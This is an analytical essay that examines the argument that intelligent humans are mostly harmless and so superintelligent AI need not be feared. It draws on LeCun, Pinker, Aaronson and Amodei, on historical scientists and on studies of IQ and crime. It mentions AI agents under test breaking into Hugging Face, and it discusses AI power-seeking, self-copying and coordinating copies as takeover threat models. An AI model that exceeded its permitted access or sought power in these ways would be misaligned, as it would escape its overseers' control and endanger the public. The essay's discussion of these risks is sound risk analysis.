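# Is superhuman problem-solving ability dangerous in itself? The argument from law-abiding geniuses

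## The argument and the claims it combines

The argument from geniuses holds that because very intelligent people mostly lead harmless lives, nobody need fear an artificial intelligence (AI) merely because it is very intelligent. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this argument to the Financial Times in October 2023: "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate." He said the two were not linked even in humans. Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) relayed his further remark that if the smartest humans did want to dominate others, Albert Einstein and his fellow scientists should have become rich and powerful, but they were neither.

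With "not even", LeCun is arguing from a harder case to an easier one. He reasons that humans have drives from evolution, and the cleverest humans still show no special appetite for power, so a machine without such drives should be less of a worry, however clever it is. He made the same argument to the TIME reporter Billy Perrigo, and offered himself as an example of a good problem-solver with no wish to be anyone's boss. Perrigo objected that the people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun answered that the urge belongs to social species with hierarchies, and that orangutans lack it. In a post that The Decoder's *'Apex species'* covers, he describes the machine he has in mind as a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

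The conceptual half of the case is older. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and concluded that the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He acknowledged that history includes despots and serial killers, but attributed them to natural selection acting on one species of primate. In *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science, he compared the fear that robots will conquer humanity to a fear that jet planes, now that they fly better than eagles, will start carrying off cattle.

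LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the evolutionary half of the argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argue that intelligence is an adaptation like horns or claws, a means that does not itself create a wish to rule. In their view, people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because intelligence happened to help our primate ancestors compete for rank. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct. They add that the humans who seek power are rarely the smartest, but they give no figures for this.

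The argument also takes a claim from the economist Robin Hanson. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he compared choosing what sort of robots to live among to choosing a foreign country to retire to. You would check whether the people there keep theft and violence down, but you would hardly bother to survey their values. Similarly, he argues that if robots get what they want mainly through trades that both sides accept, it matters little exactly what they want.

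### Terms

A handful of terms recur in this debate, most of them with a narrower sense than in ordinary talk.

*Problem-solving ability*, or *intelligence*, is skill, across many domains, at finding actions that bring about a given result. Someone who can mend a pump, plan a siege and settle a quarrel has more of it than someone who can only mend pumps. IQ, a score on standard tests, measures something narrower. A *superintelligence* is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify because it excels at only one task, but a system that outdid the best chemists, lawyers and generals at their own work would be much closer.

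An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of some result, such as a program that takes a budget and a destination and buys a ticket. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. For a climber, standing on the summit is a final goal and getting boots is an instrumental one. "Want" need not imply any feeling when the agent is a machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a system that selects the actions that improve its chances of completing a task, and for which extra resources or continued operation could become useful along the way.

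The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, if a programmer flips the sign of the score in a chess program, the same search looks just as skilfully for ways to lose. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits the thesis to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and states it roughly as the claim that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic relationship. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. A florist and a spy, for example, have different aims, but both want money and good health. Philosophers dispute how much either thesis can prove about AI.

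*Power-seeking* means acting to gain or keep control over resources, people or institutions beyond what the assigned task permits. The ticket-buying program would be power-seeking if it also gave itself a manager's access to the company's bank account. A system is *misaligned* if its goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend. In the Popular Science extract, Pinker describes an AI that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town to do it. He thinks the story is absurd, because any system clever enough to be dangerous would understand what the instruction meant, but it illustrates the term.

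### The premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from their parts, it runs:

1. Intelligence supplies no goals. Skill at reaching results does not by itself give an agent any particular result to want.
2. Very intelligent people are not unusually harmful.
3. Capable agents have lawful means to most of their ends, and so have little reason to use unlawful ones.
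4. Therefore more intelligence does not by itself make an AI system dangerous.

Premise 1 is a claim about concepts, and Pinker's essay largely defends it. The premise closely resembles the orthogonality thesis, which people who fear superintelligence also rely on. They point out that if ability brings no bad goals, it brings no good ones either. The two camps therefore agree about premise 1 more than their tone suggests.

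Premise 2 is a factual claim about human beings, so biographies or crime statistics could be evidence for or against it. It is broader than LeCun's remark, which was about a desire to dominate. Domination and harm can occur separately, since a chief executive may dominate an industry within the law, while a poisoner harms people without ruling anybody. Premise 3, Hanson's contribution, depends on institutions that determine what an agent may own, whom it can trade with, and whether a court will enforce the bargain. Hanson states this premise as a condition and urges people to put their effort into creating and preserving good law. He does not predict that robots will obey the law whatever people do.

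Any of the premises can be false while the others are true. If thinking well enough made every reasoner care about other people, premise 1 would be false, but the geniuses would still be as harmless and the lawful routes as open. Rejecting premise 1 can even be reassuring. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) doubts that intelligence and values separate in practice, and therefore dismisses the stock story of a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips.

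If a national register showed that the top scorers on IQ tests committed twice their share of fraud, that would refute premise 2. It would not refute the claim that the fraudsters had honest ways to make money, or Pinker's distinction between skill and wish, since their motives could have come from anywhere.

Premise 3 can fail for machines even if it holds for every human genius. An agent that cannot own property or enforce contracts has few lawful ways to get what its owner does not want it to have. Salib and Goldstein (2026, *Virginia Law Review*) propose giving AIs contract and property rights because this would make peaceful trade the better strategy for both humans and AIs. Thompson (2025) expects restraint under weaker conditions, based on a model in which even an acquisitive superintelligence does better by trading than by taking everything.

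The list omits two steps that people who make the argument tend to leave unstated. The first is a link between premise 2, which is about people, and the conclusion, which is about machines. LeCun's "not even" provides one way to make that link, by treating the machine as a clever person without the evolved drives. The second is an account of where an AI's goals come from if intelligence does not supply them. LeCun's answer to Perrigo was "We set their goals". Whether developers manage to set the goals they intend is a separate question, which premise 1 does not address.

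Gaps like these are common in discussions of AI risk. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and supporting premises. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one premise that the speaker had not stated. The paper uses LeCun as one of its examples, and the part of his reasoning it prints does not mention geniuses. He predicts there that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and he observes that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. His optimism therefore does not depend entirely on the comparison with Einstein. Neither does Pinker's, since in 2015 he also relied on engineers having plenty of time to build in safeguards.

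### Three meanings of "dangerous in itself"

The conclusion contains the words "by itself", and people who say that intelligence is or is not dangerous in itself may have any of three claims in mind:

- Ability alone is enough to cause harm, whatever the agent wants.
- Ability makes harmful conduct more likely.
- Ability makes harm larger if the goals are bad.

Skill with locks is not enough to make a locksmith burgle a house, so the claim that ability alone leads to harm looks false for locksmiths. Whether locksmiths burgle more often than other people has to be checked against police records. Either way, a locksmith who does turn to burglary will get into more houses than a clumsy thief would.

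Premise 1 is a reply to the claim that ability alone is enough to cause harm. If skill brings no goals with it, it does no harm until the agent gets a goal from elsewhere. (Instrumental convergence, if it holds, complicates this, because nearly any goal might then lead to harm.) Premises 2 and 3 both concern how likely harm is. Premise 2 relies on observation. If ability tended to produce harmful conduct, we should see that among the ablest people. Premise 3 gives a reason to expect less harm, which is that an agent with good lawful options gains less by breaking the law.

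None of the premises addresses how much harm AI could do with bad goals, and the people who make the argument mostly grant that danger in some form. Zador and LeCun write that AI "can (and almost certainly will)" become a weapon. LeCun told Perrigo that smarter, good AIs would take down the badly behaved ones, as police and armies do, but this is a hope about defence and doesn't make the attacker any weaker. Pinker disputes the danger more strongly, arguing that an evil genius would have to recruit a team that kept perfect secrecy and then survive betrayal, blunders and bad luck, and that a superhuman AI would be helpless without human cooperation.

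"Bad" goals in this sense need not be malicious. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, gives the example of builders who wipe out ant colonies when they clear land for a suburb. The builders have nothing against ants, but they want the land for houses and have the bulldozers to clear it. Torres was replying to Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, who had quoted Pinker's 2015 statement to support his view that AI threatens nobody's existence.

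The likelihood of harm and its size need separate treatment. In an example with invented numbers, the abler of two agents is half as likely to do serious harm in a given year, but any harm it does reaches a hundred times as many people. Expected harm is the probability multiplied by the number affected, so the abler agent's expected harm is 0.5 × 100 = 50 times the other's. A defender of premise 2 could call this agent a success because ability has made harmful conduct rarer, while a critic could accept all the same facts and call the agent dangerous because its expected harm is greater.

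### How capable AI systems are in late 2026

Pinker and LeCun were both discussing machines that nobody had built at the time. Pinker wrote in 2015 that human-level AI was "still the standard 15-to-25 years away". LeCun told the Financial Times in 2023 that no design yet existed for a system that could rival a cat at learning.

The gap has since narrowed a great deal, but recent models' results are still too uneven to describe a superintelligence. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. By the company's own figures, reproduced in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), it scores 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, but only 51.4% on AutomationBench. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), an outside comparison by the research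 firm SemiAnalysis, covers 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, law and finance. It ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but rates it poor at software engineering.

Some individual results are still striking. The newsletter article *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model took no more than three days to prove a quantum computing conjecture that had been open since 2008. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Such a list is useful for both repairing Firefox and breaking into it, and OpenAI offers the model only to security customers it has approved.

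LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of a startup, AMI Labs, which Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) profiles. He has not changed his mind. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, except in mathematics and software, it reproduces knowledge people already have, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24. This defence holds only while AI is weak, whereas the Einstein argument is meant to hold at any level of ability. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about the year's incidents with AI agents, including the July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. LeCun blamed the people who had built leaky test environments and said the agents were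 "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

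## What the lives of scientists show

People usually support Premise 2, that very intelligent people are not unusually harmful, by naming someone. LeCun named Einstein, and people who disagree with him tend to reply with the Unabomber. A biography, like a medical case report on a single patient, can establish that something happens and may suggest why, but it can't establish how often. A single example can refute the claim that great ability always leads to harm, or the claim that it never does, but hardly anybody believes either. The cases are still worth studying because they show what kind of harm very clever people have done and who gave them the means.

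### Einstein, and the physicists under Nazism

Einstein's life supports LeCun's view about as well as one life can. In 1952 the Israeli government offered him the country's presidency, and he turned it down, saying that he lacked the aptitude and experience for dealing with people. The post was largely ceremonial, so his refusal is only weak evidence that he didn't want power. In 1939 he had signed a letter, written mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about a possible German atomic bomb and urged American research. He later called signing it a mistake. The letter probably had less effect than is commonly believed, since Roosevelt's first uranium committee had a tiny budget. Einstein himself never worked on the bomb. Still, he lent his name to the start of a nuclear weapons programme, lawfully and for decent reasons, without any wish to dominate anybody.

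The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers a generation of scientists rather than one man in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, an essay he wrote in 2023 while working on AI safety at OpenAI. He concedes that some Nazis had doctorates and professorships, but he calls most of them "mediocrities" who resented first-rate colleagues such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert. He describes Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan, who both helped to found quantum mechanics, as "two of the only exceptions". On the Allied side he lists Szilard, John von Neumann, Niels Bohr, Alan Turing and many more. He concludes that the Second World War was a vast test of the orthogonality thesis, and that the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted smarter people.

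Heisenberg is an odd exception. He never joined the Nazi party, and in 1937 the SS newspaper attacked him as a "white Jew" for teaching Einstein's physics. But he stayed in Germany and led much of its wartime uranium research, and historians still argue about how hard he tried to build a weapon. Jordan is a clearer case, since he joined both the party and its storm troopers.

Aaronson's list of exceptions also leaves out two winners of the Nobel Prize in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark. Lenard backed Hitler's failed putsch in 1923 and Stark joined the Nazi party in 1930 (World Socialist Web Site, 2017). Both acted before the Nazis took power, so they weren't simply going along with the government. Both also campaigned against relativity as "Jewish" physics. Aaronson could reply that Lenard, who loathed Einstein, is the resentful type he had in mind. He may be right about Lenard's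 motive, but if resentment can make a Nobel laureate a "second-rater", the term no longer describes ability.

The record of less famous educated people is worse for the idea that learning protected people from Nazism. T-invariant's *Serving a Criminal Regime* (2025) reports that many professors joined the party before it took power in 1933, and that the universities volunteered their allegiance within months of that. DrBicuspid's *Maxillofacial surgery's dark past in Nazi Germany* puts party membership at about 45% of the medical profession and about 25% of teachers. Membership among all Germans peaked at roughly one in ten. An analysis of nearly all the surviving membership records, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The ‘Ordinary Men’ of the Nazi Party* (2026), found that members of the SS were younger, more fanatical and more educated than the rest.

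These figures are hard to interpret because education is only a rough proxy for intelligence, as party membership is for conviction. Kiel University, in an account of its 303 professors between 1932 and 1942, notes that joining the party could advance an academic career, so some of the joiners were opportunists. Their motives may not matter much to the harm done. Physics World, reviewing a history of the German Physical Society, says the society drifted into appeasing the regime and by 1942 was urging the country to mobilise its scientists, above all for nuclear work. None of this evidence shows how the twenty best physicists in Germany, the group Aaronson cares about, felt about Hitler.

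The Nazi party did not admit Jews, and the government threw them out of the universities. Minnesota Daily reports a survey by the historian Ute Deichmann, who found that 25% of Germany's chemists and 13% of its biologists emigrated or lost their posts. Many of the people on Aaronson's Allied list were Jewish or had Jewish parents, so they never had the choice that Heisenberg and Jordan had. Their opposition to Nazism is therefore very weak evidence that genius protects a person from it. Aaronson's argument still supports a narrower claim, that a government which persecutes its scientists loses them to its enemies. This seems true, and it may have affected the outcome of the war. But the winning Allies included Stalin's Soviet Union, which complicates the idea that the moral side attracted the smartest people.

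### Haber, von Neumann and Kaczynski

Fritz Haber had as good a claim to genius as most scientists who are called geniuses. He found a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air, which is the basis of the synthetic fertiliser that now helps to feed about half of humanity, and he won the Nobel Prize in chemistry for it. During the First World War he also proposed that the German army release chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it into enemy trenches. He recruited and trained the troops, and he supervised the first big attack, near Ypres in Belgium, on 22 April 1915. Estimates of the deaths that day range from under a thousand to about five thousand. By the end of the war, gas of all kinds, used by both sides, had killed around 90,000 soldiers. Three younger men in Haber's gas unit, James Franck, Gustav Hertz and Otto Hahn, later won Nobel Prizes too.

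It is unclear whether this was legal. Germany had signed the Hague agreements, which banned poisoned weapons and projectiles designed only to spread asphyxiating gas. German officials argued that a gas cylinder is not a projectile. The Allies considered prosecuting Haber but never did, and the German army made him a captain. He broke no German law, and no court ever convicted him.

Von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory and helped design the plutonium bomb and the modern computer, is famous for wanting to strike the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal. He is usually quoted as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The evidence for this quotation is weaker than its fame suggests, because a journalist reported it in Life magazine in February 1957, just after von Neumann's death, and he never had the chance to correct it. His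 testimony to a Senate hearing in 1955 was milder but consistent with the quotation. He described himself as violently opposed to communism and more militaristic than most people.

If the report is accurate, von Neumann's case shows that great skill at reasoning from a premise does not help much if the premise is a bad guess about politics. The argument for a preventive strike was roughly that war with the Soviet Union was coming sooner or later, and the Soviets would be better armed later, so fewer people would die if it happened now. Each step follows, as someone with von Neumann's gifts could easily check. But the argument depends on the forecast that war was coming anyway, and that forecast turned out to be wrong. Aaronson's list of brilliant people who chose the moral side includes von Neumann. It also includes Bertrand Russell, who in the late 1940s argued for threatening the Soviets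 with war to make them accept international control of atomic weapons.

Theodore Kaczynski looks most like a counterexample. He entered Harvard at sixteen, took a doctorate in mathematics and taught at Berkeley, then moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he sent or planted bombs that killed three people and injured 23. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, groups him with Bruce Ivins and the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Ivins was a biodefence researcher who, Amodei writes, "seems to have orchestrated" the anthrax letters of 2001. He died before any trial, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Aum Shinrikyo, whose members included trained chemists, killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

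Measured by criminal convictions, Kaczynski was more dangerous than Haber or von Neumann, who had none. The order reverses if danger is measured by how many people their work killed or might have killed. Haber could do more harm because he had a budget, factories, soldiers and a chain of command that approved of what he was doing, while Kaczynski worked alone. Some of the largest harms done by scientists were lawful where they took place, and a state ordered or at least paid for them. So even if great scientists are rarely criminals, that is poor evidence that they are not dangerous.

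Haber fits quite well the description of the "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member" that LeCun hopes for. He didn't want to rule Germany, and he offered his skill to the people who did. He also did more than obey, since he suggested the gas cylinders himself and some of the generals disliked the idea. A defender of the argument from geniuses can fairly answer that the danger here came from the German army's goals and not from Haber's intelligence. That is consistent with premise 1, but the case still counts against premise 2, which is about how much harm very intelligent people do, whoever gives the orders.

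Haber's fertiliser has kept far more people alive than his gas killed, and most great chemists never designed a weapon. Franck, who served in Haber's gas unit, chaired a committee in 1945 that urged the American government not to use the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. The cases show that when geniuses do harm, it may not look like crime, but they don't show that geniuses tend to do harm.

### How the list of geniuses gets made

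The people we call geniuses have been selected partly by their careers. They became famous for work they finished and published, usually over decades and with the help of universities and colleagues. A gifted student who goes to prison for fraud at 22 will probably never do that work, and so never gets onto a list of geniuses. Most of these lists are also lists of people we admire. A writer who concludes from their good behavior that intelligence is harmless is relying on evidence that partly reflects how the people were chosen.

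Detection creates a second gap. Amodei points out that capable offenders are hard to catch, and that Kaczynski escaped the FBI for nearly twenty years. He might have escaped for good if he had not insisted that newspapers publish his manifesto, in which his brother recognised his ideas. A small calculation with invented numbers shows what this can do to the record. Take 1,000 exceptionally clever people and 1,000 ordinary ones, with twenty serious offenders in each group. The police catch half of the ordinary offenders but only a quarter of the clever ones. The files will show ten ordinary offenders and five clever ones, and the clever group will look half as dangerous, although the true rates are identical. In general

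recorded rate = true rate × chance of being caught,

and the biographies contain no information about the last term.

It would be a mistake to lean on this too hard, though.

 

Large harms, such as a bombing or an anthrax outbreak, tend to leave evidence even when the culprit gets away. Few mass attacks are unsolved, so hidden geniuses can't have committed many. Fraud and quiet poisoning, however, can go unnoticed. Amodei mentions a bias in the opposite direction, which is that clever killers get enormous coverage because they are so unusual. Kaczynski is therefore much better known than the thousands of mathematicians who never hurt anyone. A fair sample would start with people whose ability was measured early in life and follow all of them, as studies of IQ and offending try to do.

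Some experimental evidence suggests that people associate intelligence with goodness even when given no reason to. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies (they filed their plans before collecting data) with 3,895 online participants; those in the five main studies all lived in the UK. In one of these, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. They were told that experts had rated him or it extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. They then rated the other qualities on seven-point scales.

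Participants expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was Tom or the machine. The description of intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in moral ratings, after allowing for the other factors. Participants also expected the more moral agent to be more intelligent, and this effect was slightly stronger, at about 15%. They rated an immoral Tom as less intelligent than an equally immoral OmegaAI. If people rate villains as less intelligent, they will tend to leave villains off their lists of geniuses, and this tendency may partly explain Aaronson's use of the word "mediocrities".

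"Moral" is a vague word, and a more intelligent agent might well understand moral rules better without caring about them. Myers and Everett therefore told later participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent has. They also asked separately about moral competence (knowing the norms and predicting which actions will turn out badly) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help and to be fair). In a study of 362 people, a sudden leap to superhuman intelligence raised ratings of both. Motivation ratings rose by 1.07 standard deviations for OmegaAI, the machine, and by 0.56 for Tom, the man. Participants therefore expected an agent that became better at achieving its goals to also become more motivated to act morally.

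In the last study, 365 people judged directly how the leap would change the agent, and they expected it to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous, whether it was Tom or OmegaAI. All the studies also rely on short invented stories, and asking people to rate a character before and after a dramatic change tends to encourage them to report a change. The experiments can't show whether intelligence and morality go together, but they do give a reason to distrust how easily the Einstein example persuades.

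### Why the physicists do not run the world

LeCun's remark about Einstein concerned power more than crime. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) develops the point more fully in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. When he defined intelligence in the usual broad way, as skill at reaching goals, someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person alive and Stalin the most intelligent who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel suspects that extreme power may be even less correlated with this kind of intelligence than with height, though he gives no figures.

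Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. A president commands a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate, and an individual can't replace that with intelligence. Intelligence does benefit groups, however. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain, which had many inventors like him, built an empire. Patel accepts that an AI could seek power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, and he thinks this is more plausible than a single AI outwitting the world.

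A reader who replied to Patel asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Presumably they could not, which exposes a weakness in the argument. Height is a poor guide to who plays best among professional basketball players, yet almost nobody of average height becomes one. Similarly, intelligence could be close to a requirement for gaining power and still not distinguish the powerful from their rivals, because among people who are all clever enough, success depends on other traits such as charisma, ambition and a taste for risk.

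People can also give authority and trust to a machine. In Myers and Everett's study of the sudden leap, greater intelligence raised people's trust in OmegaAI by about one standard deviation but didn't reliably change their trust in Tom. Participants still trusted Tom more overall. But if ratings like these carry over to real decisions, which nobody has shown, one check that keeps clever humans from power may work less well on clever machines.

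LeCun draws a more cheerful lesson from the same facts. According to Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation*, he argues that leaders in universities and politics already work with staff who may be more intelligent than they are in particular areas, and he expects everyone to manage a staff of intelligent machines in the same way. "I like working with people who are smarter than me," he told an Nvidia conference, according to Entrepreneur. By May 2026 he was saying, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), that "Everyone is going to be a boss" and that a sense of strategy would matter more than skill at managing humans.

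The comparison is good evidence that the cleverest person in an organization doesn't automatically take it over, but it is a weaker guide to superintelligence. A finance minister's economist knows more about economics than the minister but usually less about politics, and the minister can ask another economist or fire the first one. A superintelligence would be better than the minister at politics too, including at judging whom to believe. Advisers also sometimes do take over. Stalin rose to power as General Secretary, a post his colleagues considered dull administrative work, by using its control over appointments to fill the party with people who owed him their jobs.

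Several replies to Patel accept his point about groups but use it to argue against him. Einstein could do only one person's work, while a developer can run as many copies of an AI model as the available computers allow. A commenter on Patel's blog argues that even a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself, transfer memories and share what it has learned. Another, on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines thousands of nearly identical copies that combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. If power belongs to capable groups that cooperate well, such a system might be more powerful than any human genius could be.

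That does not follow from copying alone. The copies would need computers and electricity that somebody else owns, and they would need to share a goal and coordinate without their owners stopping them. They might also share blind spots. But given this objection, "the physicists are not running the world" is no longer reassuring, because it was a fact about individuals.

A further difficulty is that any pattern that holds between ordinary people and Einstein, however solid, covers only a short stretch at the human end of the scale. An IQ of 160 is four standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches. IQ ranks people against each other, so a machine that outperformed everyone at everything would have no meaningful score. In his essay, Aaronson expects critics to object that the intellectual gap between the mathematician Évariste Galois and the average school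 bully is microscopic next to the gap between Galois and a superintelligence. He doesn't rebut this, and says that his lack of terror is an emotional answer to an emotional question. No human sample shows whether minds far above ours would be harmless or dangerous.

In an essay published on 26 January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei tries to reason about that unsampled region by imagining more capable geniuses. He asks the reader to suppose that 50 million people appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman and able to think ten times as fast as we do. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser who has to report on the new country. The adviser would want to know what the country intends, whether terrorists or a dictator could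 use it, and how it would affect the rest of the world's economy even if it stayed peaceful.

The thought experiment is weak evidence, since Amodei made up the country and chose its size. He admits that the analogy is imperfect, because the motives of AI systems could range from complete obedience to something quite alien, and he rejects the claim that such systems must inevitably seek power. But the thought experiment does show how little the argument from geniuses would reassure the adviser, since no one would trust 50 million strangers just because Einstein had a good character.

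Amodei also accepts something close to premise 2. He thinks that in humans ability and the motive to kill on a large scale may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined temperament, a promising career and a great deal to lose. But the restraint comes mostly from the career and the temperament, and an AI model can give the biologist's skill to a disturbed loner who has the motive and neither restraint. Amodei considers the reply that most such people lack the patience for a months-long project, even with expert help at every step, but he calls this "very flimsy protection to rely on".

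## Studies of intelligence, crime and cooperation in people

National registers give a better idea than biographies of how often clever people do harm, because they cover people who never became famous. Finland, Sweden and Norway gave intelligence tests to most of the young men they called up for military service, and researchers have linked the results to criminal records. In all three countries, men with higher scores were less likely to have a record.

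### Test scores and criminal records

Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, studied 21,513 Finnish men born in 1987. The army had tested their verbal, mathematical and spatial reasoning and scored them in bands from 1 to 9. The researchers used official records to measure offending in nine ways. By age 21, men in the bottom three bands were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction as men in the top three. The gap was larger for violent crime. James Thompson (2015), in *Dull minds and criminal acts*, puts that gap at about tenfold between the bottom fifth of men and the top fifth.

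The relation between intelligence and offending is close to a straight line, with a slight bend at each end. Men in the second-lowest band of scores offended a little more than men in the lowest, perhaps because some of the least able live under a carer's supervision. In the highest bands, the decline levels off and may reverse slightly, as the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams notes in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*. Schwartz told Quartz that crime in the top band was still "much, much lower" than among people with very low scores.

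The top band is not very exclusive, though. If the Finnish scale uses the usual nine bands, the top one contains the highest-scoring 4% of men and starts at an IQ of about 126. In a normal distribution, only about a dozen of the 21,513 would score above 149, and probably nobody would score above 160. The study is therefore good evidence about clever people in general, but weak evidence about geniuses. It also leaves out women, who did not have to serve, and a commenter on James Thompson's blog points out that it omits men who chose civilian service or failed the medical.

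The gradient is even steeper in Norwegian data. *Initiation into crime* (Galloway and Pudney, 2011) followed everyone born in Norway between 1977 and 1981 and recorded when the police first charged them with an offence. Among the men, the peak risk of a first charge was 6 to 17 times higher in the lowest ability group than in the highest, depending on the type of crime. The gap was widest for theft and violence and narrowest for alcohol and drug offences. Intelligence may be most useful in economic crimes, such as some forms of white-collar crime, but the study left these out because there were too few cases to analyse in detail.

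### Comparing brothers

A child's family could produce this pattern even if intelligence had no effect on crime. Neglect, for instance, might both lower children's test scores and make them more violent. Researchers can check this by comparing brothers who grew up together, since they share most of their family background.

Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, used Swedish registers to study cognitive ability and convictions for violent crime up to 2009 among 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975. The sample included 119,195 pairs of full brothers. Among these brothers, the coefficient for the link between ability and violent crime was −0.19 when the researchers ignored family relationships, but −0.10 when they compared each man with his own brother.

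These coefficients come from a probit model, which converts a score into a probability along an S-shaped curve, so they have to be converted into risks. About 6.6% of the full brothers had a violent conviction. For a man with that level of risk, a score one band higher (about 7.5 IQ points) goes with a risk of about 4.5% if the coefficient is −0.19, and about 5.4% if it is −0.10.

Family background probably explains some of the link, but less than the nearly half that the comparison of brothers suggests. Every test has some random error, and because brothers tend to have similar scores, error makes up a larger share of the differences between them. This weakens any link measured from those differences. Frisell and colleagues calculated that if family background played no part, error alone would weaken the coefficient to between −0.14 and −0.17, assuming that the test was about as reliable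 as similar ones. The actual coefficient was −0.10, which is weaker than error alone would explain.

Comparing brothers can't settle whether intelligence itself reduces crime. It removes influences that brothers share more closely than they share intelligence, but not traits they share to about the same degree, which probably include impulsiveness. The brother with the higher intelligence score may also be less impulsive, and that may be what keeps him out of court.

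Sofi Oskarsson of Örebro University and her colleagues later studied about 495,000 Swedish men who had a parent with a criminal conviction. The risk of conviction was 60% to 82% lower for men in the highest ability group than for men in the lowest, depending on the type of crime. The gap narrowed only somewhat when the researchers compared brothers. The pattern therefore also holds in families where crime is more common.

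### Oleson's high-IQ offenders

All these studies count only the people the police caught. Surveys that ask people what they have done avoid this problem, though they depend on honest answers. Stewart-Williams's *Smarter People Are Less Violent* describes a survey in which 16.3% of people with IQs in the 70s reported violent behaviour, against 2.9% of those with IQs between 120 and 129. The link is sometimes much weaker. The encyclopedia article *Intelligence and Crime* describes a study of 257 high-school students in San Diego in which IQ had a correlation of −0.08 with minor offences and −0.16 with serious ones. IQ therefore accounted for less than 3% of the variation in serious offences between students.

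The main survey with contrary results is by James Oleson, a criminologist at the University of Auckland. According to his slides, *Criminal Genius*, he asked 465 people with a mean IQ of 148.7 whether they had ever committed any of 72 offences, ranging from abuse of work privileges to homicide. He put the same questions to 756 controls with a mean IQ of 115.4. The high-IQ group reported higher rates for 50 of the 72 offences, including arson, fraud and kidnapping as well as trespassing and copyright violations.

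Oleson and Chappell (2012), in *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores*, analysed eight offences that they classed as violent, including attempted suicide. More of the high-IQ group than of the controls said they had committed these offences, and the high-IQ group reported more arrests but fewer convictions. If the answers are true, very clever offenders escape conviction more often, and court records understate their offending.

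Oleson's sampling makes the comparison hard to trust. Most of the high-IQ group belonged to a society that admits only the top 0.1% of scorers, and people who join such a society may be unusual in other ways. Others came from elite universities, and a small number were in prison in the United States or Britain. Oleson added no prisoners to the control group, which consisted of students on a distance-learning course. Including prisoners in only one group tends to raise that group's crime rate, whatever the effect of IQ.

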